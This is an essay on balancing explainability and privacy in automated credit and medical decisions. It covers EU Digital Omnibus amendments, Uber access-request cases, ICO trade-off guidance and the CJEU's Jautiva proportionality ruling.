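Samuelson (2026), an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, claims in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* that a different approach can provide privacy without any loss of quality. An encoder, a neural network that stays inside the bank, compresses each customer's record into a few numbers. Only these numbers leave the bank, and an outside model uses them to make predictions.

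He tested the system on two credit datasets and a set of mammograms. The encoder reduced each record to two numbers, even in the credit dataset that had 737 inputs per application. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prediction | Ordinary model | Differential privacy | Compressed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment difficulties, Home Credit | 0.758 | 0.743 | 0.773 |
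| Card default, Taiwan | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.779 |
| Breast cancer, mammograms | 0.608 | 0.570 | 0.625 |

The compressed records gave slightly better results than the originals in all three tests. This makes sense because the encoder also learns from the correct answers during training and does part of the prediction itself, so the compressed version has more trained layers than the ordinary model it is compared with. None of the mammogram models was good enough to be of much use to a doctor.

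Samuelson proves that nobody can reliably reconstruct the full record from the two numbers, because many different records produce the same pair. This guarantee is much weaker than differential privacy. Rounding a salary to the nearest dollar is also irreversible, but it still reveals the salary. Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about whether Anna's record was used, even if the observer already knows every other record, and the proof about compression sets no such limit.

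In Samuelson's own tests, attackers who tried to rebuild the original records did no better than a simple guess on any of eight datasets. Attackers who tried to infer a single chosen attribute succeeded on two of the eight, but not on the credit or mammogram data. The privately trained systems did worse against both attacks, but private training is not meant to disguise the details a customer submits for a prediction.

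These credit and mammogram tests measured predictions but did not test explanations. If the outside model's explanation for a refusal is "the second number", the applicant learns nothing. The bank would have to run the encoder and the model together to trace the decision back to her income and balance. It has the encoder, so it can do this, but the resulting explanation could reveal information about former borrowers, just as an ordinary one can.

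### How much explanation the protection costs

No single figure captures how much private training degrades models and their explanations, partly because the studies measure different things. The effect can be very small on large tables with few inputs. Private training lowered the AUC in Samuelson's two credit tests by 0.016 and 0.009, although these figures do not measure the effect on explanations. Manna and Sett cite experiments by Bozorgpanah and others in which moderate masking of data tables before training changed attributions very little. Masking differs from differential privacy, but the result is encouraging for a bank with millions of records and a dozen inputs.

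Models trained with differential privacy are harder to explain when the data are images or short texts. Besides the results on X-rays and film reviews, Manna and Sett cite a medical imaging study by Lucieri and colleagues, in which differential privacy made the concept detectors less accurate and less consistent. Pi adds that in the same study, concept-based explanations needed an extra training procedure to work with private models.

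How much the model has to learn from private data also matters. Huang and colleagues kept accuracy high with privacy budgets from 0.5 to 8, but they started with networks already trained on general images. They did not test whether the explanations remained useful, and they say this still needs study. According to Dhaini and colleagues, the attack study by Liu and others found that private training severely damaged both predictions and explanations.

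The effect of noise also depends on the form of the explanation. In the example from the first section, the applicant's balance contributed −0.22 to her score and her income −0.03. Noise that shifted each figure by 0.05 would still leave her balance as the main reason, so a letter that names the main reason can stay correct with far more noise than one that gives an exact target.

The conflict between private training and useful explanations may be slight for a bank with a simple credit score. It is much more serious for a hospital that trains a network from scratch on a few thousand scans and wants a reliable way to see which parts of a scan influenced the network's output.

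A bank could check how much its advice depends on chance by training several private models with the same settings and comparing the balances they require. If those balances ranged from $11,000 to $14,000, it could give applicants that range. But each additional model whose results it disclosed would use more of the privacy budget.

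## The European Union's revision of its data rules

Lawmakers can reduce both explainability and privacy, whereas an engineer who adds noise during training gives up some explainability to gain some privacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and several other laws. Its stated aims are simpler rules and lower costs. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the Commission estimates savings of up to €5 billion by 2029.

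The Commission can only propose changes. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text. They have completed this process for the changes to the AI Act but not for those to the GDPR.

### The AI Act amendments

Parliament adopted the AI Act amendments on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), and they became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation postpones the transparency duties of companies that supply credit-scoring systems until 2 December 2027. It also postpones Article 26(11), which requires a bank to tell applicants that such a system helps decide their case, until the same date. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

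Article 50, on chatbots and AI-generated content, mostly kept its original start date of August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial, a requirement that has little to do with explaining decisions.

The delay happened mainly because technical standards were not ready. Loan applicants have to wait longer for information, and former borrowers get no extra privacy in return.

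### The GDPR amendments in December 2026

The GDPR amendments have moved slowly. *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (Tar, 2026) reported in June that a draft Council position had too little support to go to a vote. Ambassadors again failed to agree on 7 October but reached an agreement on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

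Parliament must consider more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects it to adopt its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council cannot start before then, so the GDPR still applies unchanged. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a draft from two parliamentary committees keeps most of the safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft. The full Parliament may still reject these safeguards.

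| Subject | GDPR now | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 | Parliament | Effect of the Commission's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access requests | Controller may refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests | Controller may also refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection | Some new limit probably remains | No position; committee draft has safeguards | Explanation down, privacy down |
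| Automated decisions | Prohibited, with exceptions | Permitted, under conditions | Change apparently dropped | No position; committee draft has safeguards | Explanation similar on paper, privacy down |
| Personal data | Information about an identifiable person | Not personal for a company that cannot identify the person | Present definition kept, new article on pseudonymisation | No position | Explanation mostly down, privacy down |
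| AI training | Needs a legal basis, often a case-by-case balance of interests | Expressly accepts AI development as a possible legitimate interest | Similar, with weaker safeguards | No position | Explanation little changed, privacy down |

### What Uber drivers learned from access requests

Grant and Wischik wrote about four Uber drivers who threatened legal action to get their data. In a case that did reach the Amsterdam courts, six drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and, in a similar case, its competitor Ola to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

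Four drivers brought a related case after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and Uber closed their accounts. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the computer's result, which the drivers could hardly have checked themselves.

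Passengers had an interest in these cases too. A rating is data about both the driver and the passenger who gave it, and a driver who works out who gave him one star may remember where that person lives. When the Amsterdam District Court first heard the transparency case in 2021, it ordered Uber to give the drivers their individual ratings in anonymised form. A driver could then see whether a few very bad ratings had pulled down his average. It would be harder for him to prove that one of them came from a passenger he had refused to drive because she was drunk, since he would need to connect the rating to a trip, which could identify her.

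Giving the drivers an explanation conflicted with the passengers' privacy, but removing the passengers' identities resolved most of the conflict. The conflict would not have justified refusing the drivers everything.

The Dutch data protection authority examined similar practices at Uber after complaints from 171 French drivers, and in August 2026 it fined the company about €825 million. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The case covered 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of Article 13, the duty to inform people when collecting their data.

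### Limiting access requests

People do not currently have to give a reason for an access request. In 2023, in *FT v DW*, the Court of Justice ruled that a patient could demand a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible malpractice claim. The Commission would let controllers refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Controllers would also need only reasonable grounds to believe a request is excessive.

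This would affect explanations directly, because the right to an explanation of an automated decision is part of the right of access in Article 15. In the 2021 case, Uber argued that the drivers were abusing their rights, since they and their union also wanted evidence about their employment status. The court rejected that argument, but it might have decided differently under the Commission's wording.

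Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that workers would probably have to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or get legal help to obtain information their employer already holds. The institute has an obvious interest in the matter, and nobody can be sure how judges would have applied the amendments in those cases. But the main point is hard to dispute, because workers who don't yet know what a system did can't easily say which records they need.

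The refused loan applicant would be in a somewhat better position than the drivers, because the Court of Justice has said that the explanation serves her right to contest an automated decision, which is a data protection right. The bank would struggle to argue that her request had a purpose unrelated to data protection. It would have a better argument if she wanted the same information for a discrimination claim, although she might well want it for both purposes.

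Supporters of a limit are concerned about a real problem: some people send requests hoping the company will make a mistake and have to pay compensation, and others offer to withdraw a request in return for money. The Commission gives such examples in the recitals to its proposal. But a rule against these tactics could describe them without mentioning employment disputes or court evidence. It might not need to add much, because the GDPR already lets companies refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests.

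The Council's position on the limit on access requests is less clear. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, lists several major changes that an early Council draft removed. The limit is not among them, which suggests that the draft kept some version of it.

### Rewording the rule on automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Commission would replace this right with a list of conditions under which companies may make such decisions. EDRi (2026) objects that this turns a prohibition into a permission. The Commission would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision, and this change may matter more in practice.

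At present, if staff could have done the work equally well, that can count against a company that says it had to automate. Under the Commission's text, Uber could argue that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with drivers, even though staff could have examined the cases. The bank could argue the same about credit scoring.

The revision could entitle more applicants to an explanation under the GDPR, because banks would have less reason to have an employee sign off on scores just to avoid the rules on automated decisions, and might automate more decisions openly. Applicants would still have a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. But they would lose some of their ability to object to automation in the first place, and a good explanation would not replace that ability.

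The early Council draft dropped the redesign of Article 22. White's summary of the October text in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* does not mention such a change.

### Deciding when data are personal

Pseudonymised data have a code in place of a name, and somebody else may hold the key. The Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that such data are not always personal data for everyone. The Commission wanted to write a broad version of this ruling into the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, even if somebody else does.

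Suppose an outside firm builds the bank's model from coded loan records and cannot tell that one of them is Anna's. Under the Commission's version, the GDPR would not apply to the firm's use of that record, so it would not require the firm to protect the record or to answer Anna if she asked what the firm held and how it was used. She would lose both privacy and access because both depend on the same definition of personal data.

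But the refused applicant might get a fuller explanation. Under the recitals to the Commission's proposal, passing information to somebody who can identify the person makes it personal data only for the recipient. The firm could therefore send the applicant Anna's coded record as an example without breaching the GDPR, even if the applicant recognised her. The applicant probably wouldn't breach it either, since the regulation does not cover purely personal activities. This is the only part of the proposal that could clearly allow fuller explanations by reducing privacy.

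The Council of the EU's withdrawn June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), takes the opposite approach. If a firm makes such data available to people who can identify Anna, the data may become personal data for the firm as well as for the recipients, which would protect Anna much better.

White reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data in October, while Rijo describes the result as a "relative" definition with a new article on pseudonymisation. Both descriptions can be right, because the Court already interprets the existing definition as relative. Data protection authorities had opposed the Commission's version, and European Data Protection Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

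Businesses want more certainty about coded data. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, welcomes the proposal partly for that reason in its position paper *Digital omnibus* (2026), and the law firm Noerr considers the Commission's relative approach right in principle. The Council would address this by having the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issue an opinion on how to pseudonymise and anonymise data effectively. Such guidance could also help with explanations. A bank that wants to describe three past borrowers to an applicant would have a published standard to follow. Without one, it might disclose too much or nothing.

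### Using personal data to train AI

Companies already rely on "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data without consent. They must show that the processing is necessary and that their interests are not outweighed by those of the people whose data they use. The Commission proposed an article confirming that AI development can be such an interest, with safeguards that included greater transparency and an unconditional right to object.

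The Council kept the article but apparently not that right. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy organisation that Max Schrems founded, points out that the Council's version refers only to existing duties and to the ordinary right to object, which applies in specific cases. The Council protects people less than the Commission did on this point, but more on the definition of personal data.

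Schrems calls the article a "digital expropriation", and noyb says it would make processing in the context of AI automatically lawful, which may be too strong. The Council's June draft still let people's rights override a company's interest, especially when the person is a child, and Rudl reports that Article 6, which contains this balancing test, remains the legal basis in the October text. But the test offers little protection if nobody checks the balancing, and people are unlikely to object if they don't know that a company trained a model on their old messages.

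The June draft treats sensitive data, such as facts about health, separately. It would allow small amounts to remain in training data by accident if the developer had tried to keep them out. If removing them meant rebuilding the model, the developer would instead have to stop the model from using them to produce outputs or disclosing them. The membership inference experiments suggest that this is hard to guarantee, because a model can reveal something about a training record without displaying it.

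### When explanation and privacy fall together

In the loan and X-ray examples, giving one person an explanation could reduce another person's privacy. Under much of the Digital Omnibus, the same person would lose both explanation and privacy. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes access to one's own data in the right to data protection. If Uber can refuse a driver his file, he has less control over his personal data and less chance of learning why his account was closed. The refusal gives passengers no extra privacy if Uber could have sent him the ratings in anonymised form.

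The changes serve a third interest, such as lower costs for companies or faster development of AI, which are legitimate aims. A small business may find an access request expensive to answer, and the Council wants the Commission to report on whether smaller firms' obligations are proportionate. But the €5 billion estimate covers the whole package, including changes to cookie rules and the reporting of security incidents, so it does not show how much companies would save by refusing more access requests. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, which might have shown this. Members of Parliament will therefore have to decide on the limit without knowing how much it would save, although the Uber cases give them a fairly good idea of what workers might no longer find out.

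## Choosing openly: official guidance on trade-offs and the arguments for and against

Companies, like lawmakers, may have to choose between explainability and privacy. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator expects companies to compare their options before deciding and to record their reasons.

The Information Commission took over the work of the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), on 30 September 2026. The regulator's role and powers stayed the same, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement from DCMS, the responsible ministry.

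### The ICO's procedure

In July 2019 two members of the ICO's staff, Binns and Gallo, published a blog post about conflicting values in AI systems. One of their examples was "explainability and security", where security partly meant the privacy of people in the training data. Recent research had shown that some explanations made it easier to infer private facts about those people. Binns and Gallo did not know how likely or severe this risk was. They advised organisations to follow the research and consider who might realistically attack the system and what access that person would have.

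The law firm Covington summarised the full post, which set out five steps for managing trade-offs. The steps survive, with additions, in the ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, a chapter of guidance last updated in March 2023. An organisation should:

1. identify possible trade-offs when it designs or buys a system, and assess how they might affect people;
2. look for technical methods that reduce the need for a trade-off, and consider those it can apply with proportionate effort;
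3. set clear criteria for the final decision and make clear who is accountable for it, with independent approval;
4. explain the trade-off, where appropriate, to the people affected or to staff who review the system's output;
5. review the decision regularly, taking account of new methods and of the views of people whose data the system uses.

The organisation should document all this well enough for an auditor to check. The record should include the risks to individuals and the reasons for adopting or rejecting particular methods and for putting one value ahead of another. If no balance complies with data protection law, the organisation should be ready to stop using the system. A company that buys its software has to evaluate the trade-offs itself, and the ICO advises it to choose another product if it cannot tell whether the first one is lawful.

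The search for better methods comes before any ranking of values. A bank that follows the steps in order would first check whether a less revealing explanation would serve the applicant, and then ask whose interest matters more.

The ICO also warns against leaving the decision to a formula. Differential privacy can limit the chance that someone identifies a person in a dataset, but it does not measure how much harm that would do. A privacy budget of 1 gives the same guarantee to a bank's customers and to the patients of an HIV clinic. The organisation still has to justify its choice, even when it cannot put numbers on the values involved.

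Another chapter, the ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, adds that organisations should not confuse their commercial interests with data protection and cannot "trade away" compliance with the law. A bank may therefore choose between lawful explanations, but it must give its applicants one.

The ICO's audit toolkit is less careful. *Information security and integrity* states that a more explainable model carries a greater risk of membership inference. The experiments described earlier do not support this general rule, because leakage varied greatly between explanation methods and datasets. An engineer who took the toolkit literally might withhold an almost harmless explanation, such as a letter that gives two reasons for a decision.

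A more basic weakness is that an organisation can follow every step of the procedure and still reach the result it wanted. The guidance requires independent approval but does not require it to come from outside the organisation. A written record helps mainly if a regulator, a court or a well-informed complainant eventually reads it.

### The guidance in December 2026

The steps are not binding, and their wording may soon change. In January 2026 the ICO's website listed its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, which contains these chapters, as under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That Act changed British data protection law, including the rules on automated decisions.

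Since 12 May 2026 the regulator has also had a legal duty to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Arnold & Porter expects the code to take effect in 2027 (*UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. The code still seemed some way off in November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it.

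Separate guidance on automated decisions was closer to completion. The ICO (2026) consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May and planned a final version for the summer. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the draft would entitle people to information about the actual outcome and the aspects of their case that influenced it, and that a company could not simply repeat its general privacy notice.

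### A hospital and a lender follow the steps

The ICO uses the example of a model that predicts when a patient will leave hospital. It considers membership inference more serious when the training records come from a group such as patients with dementia.

Suppose a hospital trains such a model on the records of 3,000 former patients of its dementia ward. A nurse wants to know why the model predicts that a patient will stay three more weeks, and the patient's daughter may ask too.

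The hospital first identifies who could be harmed, mainly the 3,000 former patients. It then considers whether to show the nurse three similar patients, a full table of attributions, or a short statement that the main reasons are a recent fall and the lack of a place in a care home. The short statement is enough for the nurse to notice a mistake, for instance if the care home confirmed a place that morning. The daughter can understand it too, and neither of them sees another patient's record.

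That settles the form of the explanation, but the hospital must still decide whether to train the model with differential privacy. With only 3,000 records, the noise may make the predictions worse and the stated reasons less stable. The hospital could test several privacy budgets and have a committee, including a doctor and a relative of a former patient, review the results. If only ward staff can query the model, the committee may reasonably accept weaker protection. If the hospital plans to sell the model to other organisations, which could then examine its internal workings, privacy should count for much more.

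The lender in this comparison has a model with 12 inputs, trained on the records of a million borrowers, and a record of an old loan is usually less sensitive than a record of dementia. The lender also has enough records to add noise during training with a fairly small loss of accuracy. It might note in its file that staff considered comparing the applicant with real borrowers but rejected the idea because a figure based on her own data served her better.

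The lender faces a harder choice when it checks for discrimination. Binns and Gallo point out that this normally requires data on legally protected characteristics. To find out whether its model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group, the lender would have to ask borrowers for their ethnicity or infer it. It could limit the intrusion by asking a voluntary sample and keeping the answers from loan officers, but it would still hold sensitive data it did not need for lending.

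Both organisations would normally have to record this analysis in a data protection impact assessment, which British and EU law require before high-risk processing begins. The ICO expects the assessment to describe any trade-offs and show that the organisation considered less risky alternatives. If the organisation cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before starting the processing.

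### The case for a conscious choice

The argument for choosing consciously is that an unexamined default still favours somebody. If the hospital never discusses differential privacy, for example, its engineers will probably train the model without adding noise. The former patients will then have less protection, although nobody decided that their privacy mattered less.

The default is often a software setting, like the one that determined how much of Anna's record the refused applicant would see. An engineer who doesn't know about the setting can't use it to weigh explainability against privacy.

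Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) report in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* that many developers are unaware of such conflicts. Without an organisational policy, the outcome can depend on what individual team members know and prefer. They also cite an analysis which found that influential machine-learning papers emphasised performance far more than almost any other value. This is only indirect evidence of what companies do, but it suggests that teams that don't consider these conflicts may favour accuracy by default over both explainability and privacy.

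Developers' priorities may also differ from those of the people affected. In a 2022 survey by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, which Sanderson and colleagues cite, AI practitioners rated values such as privacy and transparency as less important than a representative sample of Americans did. Survey answers do not show how someone would act under a deadline, but these give an organisation a reason to ask people outside the development team.

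Some organisations don't know that they have a decision to make. Arnold & Porter describe ICO research on recruitment, which found that many employers using automated tools were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Several did not know or acknowledge this. Such an employer is unlikely to have considered what explanation it owes a rejected candidate, or whose data the explanation might reveal.

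The last part of the argument is that no single priority suits every case. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes starting with the context, which includes the audience, the possible harm and the law, and then examining the available tools. The final step is to choose how much to explain, weighing the costs and benefits of explanation. The dementia ward shows why this is sensible, since the same model needs stronger protection once it leaves the hospital.

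Other values can also matter, depending on the context. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) discusses how privacy conflicts with fairness and robustness as well as with explainability. If a hospital adds noise to protect its patients' privacy, predictions may worsen most for a small ethnic group, because the model had few records from that group to learn from. A committee that weighed only privacy against explainability would miss this effect on fairness.

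### Ranking, scoring and justifying

Sanderson and colleagues compare five ways of resolving trade-offs. The simplest is to treat one value as dominant. This takes little effort but rules out compromise, and they associate it with organisations that want to look ethical at minimal cost. The demand to decide "which value comes first" is poor advice if it means choosing a value in this way.

In one of the other approaches, developers draw a diagram at the design stage that links each possible model and type of data to the values it helps or harms. In another, they start from a specific danger, such as fraud, accept some loss of privacy to reduce it, and then add safeguards to limit the damage. Sanderson and colleagues warn that these safeguards may be inadequate and that this second approach tends to address ethics late in a project.

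A numerical ranking gives each option a score for every value and combines the scores with weights that add up to one. With two values, the formula is

*score = w · usefulness + (1 − w) · protection*,

where *w* is the weight given to explanation. For the dementia ward, the hospital might use these invented figures:

| What the nurse receives | Usefulness to the nurse | Protection of former patients |
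|---|---|---|
| Records of three similar patients | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A short statement of the main reasons | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| No explanation | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If both values count equally, the options score 0.55, 0.75 and 0.50, so the short statement ranks first. It also ranks first at any weight between about 0.22 and 0.75. Two committee members could therefore disagree strongly about the importance of privacy and still recommend the same explanation, unless one of them held a fairly extreme view.

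The result depends on the scores in the table. If an engineer scored the short statement at just 0.5 for protection, it would win only at weights between about 0.42 and 0.60. Sanderson and colleagues warn that such scores can be subjective. A committee that debates the weights but accepts the engineer's scores without discussion may overlook the more important numbers.

The remaining approach comes from medical ethics and sets six conditions for overriding a value:

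1. There is a stronger justification for the value that takes priority.
2. Overriding the other value has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The infringement is as small as the purpose allows.
5. The organisation minimises the harmful effects.
6. It treats everyone affected impartially.

The bank's plan to send Anna's details to the refused applicant fails the third condition, because the bank could give the applicant better advice using her own data. A hospital that wants to show a doctor the scans of two earlier children with a rare heart defect has a much stronger case. Artificial images may not exist for such a rare condition, and the doctor is bound by professional secrecy. The hospital would still have to leave out the names and any scans the doctor does not need.

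Even these conditions leave a lot to judgement. Suppose a method slightly improves explanations for thousands of applicants but exposes the data of a few unusual borrowers. Someone who wants the greatest total benefit might accept it, while someone who gives priority to the worst-off person would probably reject it. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that different developers may reach different conclusions from the same facts. They add that AI development lacks medicine's long professional history and its means of holding practitioners accountable.

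Their own proposal combines the approaches. Developers should look for conflicts at the start, set priorities with whichever method fits the project, and write down their reasons. This is similar to the ICO's procedure, although the ICO puts more emphasis on who approves the decision.

### Explanation is part of data protection

One reply to the argument for a conscious choice is that it wrongly sets explanation against data protection. Under the GDPR, a person's right to an explanation is part of her right of access to her own data. The British draft guidance also treats information about an automated decision as a requirement of data protection law. A bank that cites data protection as a reason not to explain a decision may therefore be breaking data protection law.

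This is a good objection to ranking privacy above explainability as if they were unrelated concerns. When a bank considers using Anna's record in a letter to an applicant, both people have data protection rights. But the objection mainly changes the question that the decision-maker should ask. Their interests still conflict, and somebody has to decide how much of Anna's data the applicant may see.

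Vincent Müller goes further in *Deep opacity and AI*, arguing that opaque systems are bad for privacy as well as for explanation. Sometimes the experts who run a system know what it does, but the people whose data it uses do not. In other cases, the experts don't know either, or could not possibly find out. People cannot give informed consent to processing that nobody can describe to them, and experts cannot guarantee anonymity in a system they do not understand.

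The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that harm is more likely when AI systems are opaque or when people don't know that AI is being used on them.

Müller's argument is strongest for explanations given to people inside the organisation. If the hospital's engineers can see that their model has memorised one patient's unusual record, they can retrain it before anybody exploits the fault, so more explanation leads to more privacy. This does not mean the hospital should give the same technical report to every customer, because the report might help an attacker find the patient. The argument therefore supports the view that the audience matters, and it is a strong reason not to treat secrecy as the safe default.

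### Disclosing less, or using better methods

The auction described earlier is a small counterexample to Grant and Wischik's claim that one cannot have both explainability and privacy, because a signal that the first bid had arrived satisfied both requirements. A designer who asked only which value should come first might have shown Bidder 1 either every bid or none of them.

The solution was possible because the designer had stated exactly what each person needed to know and what had to stay hidden. Real organisations seldom do this. "Explain the decision" could mean telling the applicant which balance she needs or proving that the bank treats women fairly, which require different information. "Protect privacy" could mean hiding Anna's income or hiding the fact that she borrowed at all. A designer has to choose what each demand means before looking for a solution that satisfies both.

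The signal also protects Bidder 2 only if somebody else could have made the first bid. If there were just two bidders and Bidder 1 had not bid, he would know that Bidder 2 had. The same problem arises with the rare heart defect, where even a vague description may fit only one former patient. Careful disclosure can remove a conflict, as the auction shows, but it works less well in small groups.

Some researchers hope that better models will remove more of the conflict. One approach is to use causal models, which are supposed to rely only on factors that cause the outcome. An ordinary model uses anything that predicts the outcome in its training data, including accidental patterns. For example, if borrowers with a certain e-mail provider happened to default more often in one year, an ordinary credit model might use this, but a causal model should ignore it and use income and debts.

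A causal model could help with both explainability and privacy. An applicant can act on a reason that actually affects her ability to repay. Causal relationships also hold for new borrowers, so the model should behave much the same on people in the training data as on everyone else, which makes membership inference harder. Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020) reported in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* that causal models resisted membership inference much better than ordinary ones.

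It can be hard to know which causes a causal model should include. Experts can make a reasonable guess for a simple loan, but a chest X-ray with tens of thousands of pixels may have no usable causal description, and the shape of the heart would still be both medical evidence and a way to recognise the patient. A causal model can also leak personal information if its developers have only a few records. The approach is a good reason to spend longer on the ICO's second step, but not for a hospital to postpone a decision about the system it uses now.

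A company can also misuse the promise of better methods. If it keeps refusing to give explanations because a privacy-preserving technique is still under development, it has in practice put privacy, or its own convenience, ahead of explainability.

### Who should do the weighing

The most serious objection is that developers should not be the ones making these choices, even if the choices are necessary. The people harmed by a bad choice, such as former borrowers, usually have no contract with the developer and may never hear of the decision. The company also has an interest in the result, since its cheapest option may be to explain little and do little to protect privacy.

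The ICO partly agrees. It tells organisations that they cannot delegate these matters to data scientists, because senior managers are accountable too. This moves the decision up to senior managers but keeps it within the company. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. A small lender that buys a scoring system may be unable to change how the system was trained, however carefully the lender documents its own priorities.

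Legislatures can set minimum rights that developers may not trade away, such as the right to learn the main reasons for a refusal. Courts and regulators can settle disputes about particular data. Developers still have to choose between methods that meet those minimum standards, because a legislature cannot set the noise level for every model. The reply is therefore a strong argument against giving developers unlimited discretion, but they still need to choose consciously within the law.

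### How courts choose: proportionality

European courts do not usually ask in general terms whether transparency matters more than privacy. They apply the principle of proportionality to a particular measure. A law that interferes with privacy must have a legal basis, leave the core of the right intact and pursue a legitimate aim. It must also be:

- *appropriate*, meaning that it actually helps to achieve the aim;
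- *necessary*, meaning that no less intrusive measure would do;
- *proportionate in the strict sense*, meaning that the benefit justifies the remaining harm.

The Court of Justice applied this test to company records in *Jautiva*, a ruling of 3 September 2026. Latvia published data on all shareholders of public limited companies, including their names, personal identification numbers, contact addresses and shareholdings. Anyone could download the data in bulk without giving their name. Seventeen minority shareholders challenged the law before Latvia's Constitutional Court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

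According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the judges accepted that the publication had a legal basis and did not destroy the core of the right to privacy. They still considered it a serious interference because strangers could keep and spread the data, and use it to build a profile of someone's wealth and investments.

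The judges then considered Latvia's aims separately. Publishing the details of small shareholders did not appear to serve any useful purpose in protecting people who do business with a company. Less intrusive measures were available for fighting money laundering and enforcing sanctions. Latvia could give access only to people who show a legitimate interest. To enforce sanctions, it could also publish only the data of people on sanctions lists. The Court concluded that the GDPR does not allow unconditional online access of this kind.

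The ruling concerned a public register, not explanations of automated decisions, but its reasoning applies quite well to them. Sending Anna's record to the refused applicant might pass the test of appropriateness, but it would fail the test of necessity, so nobody would have to decide whether Anna's privacy is worth more than the applicant's explanation.

If the applicant alleged discrimination, a court could start with totals and then turn to confidential inspection. It would reach the final, strict balancing only if these measures could not settle the claim. The test consists mostly of looking for a less harmful alternative, as in the ICO's second step, but a judge with no stake in the result decides whether the organisation looked hard enough.

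Limiting access to people with a legitimate interest also has a drawback. In *Jautiva* the Court followed its 2022 ruling against public registers of companies' ultimate owners. Allioui (2026), in *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, calls the 2022 ruling a serious setback for financial transparency and describes the anger of activists who had relied on open registers. Others saw it as a victory for data protection and the rule of law.

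An applicant who was refused a loan can easily show why she wants to know the reasons. A journalist who suspects a lender of discrimination but has never applied for a loan may find it much harder to justify a request. If people must prove an interest before they can see the evidence, the journalist may need some of that evidence to qualify.
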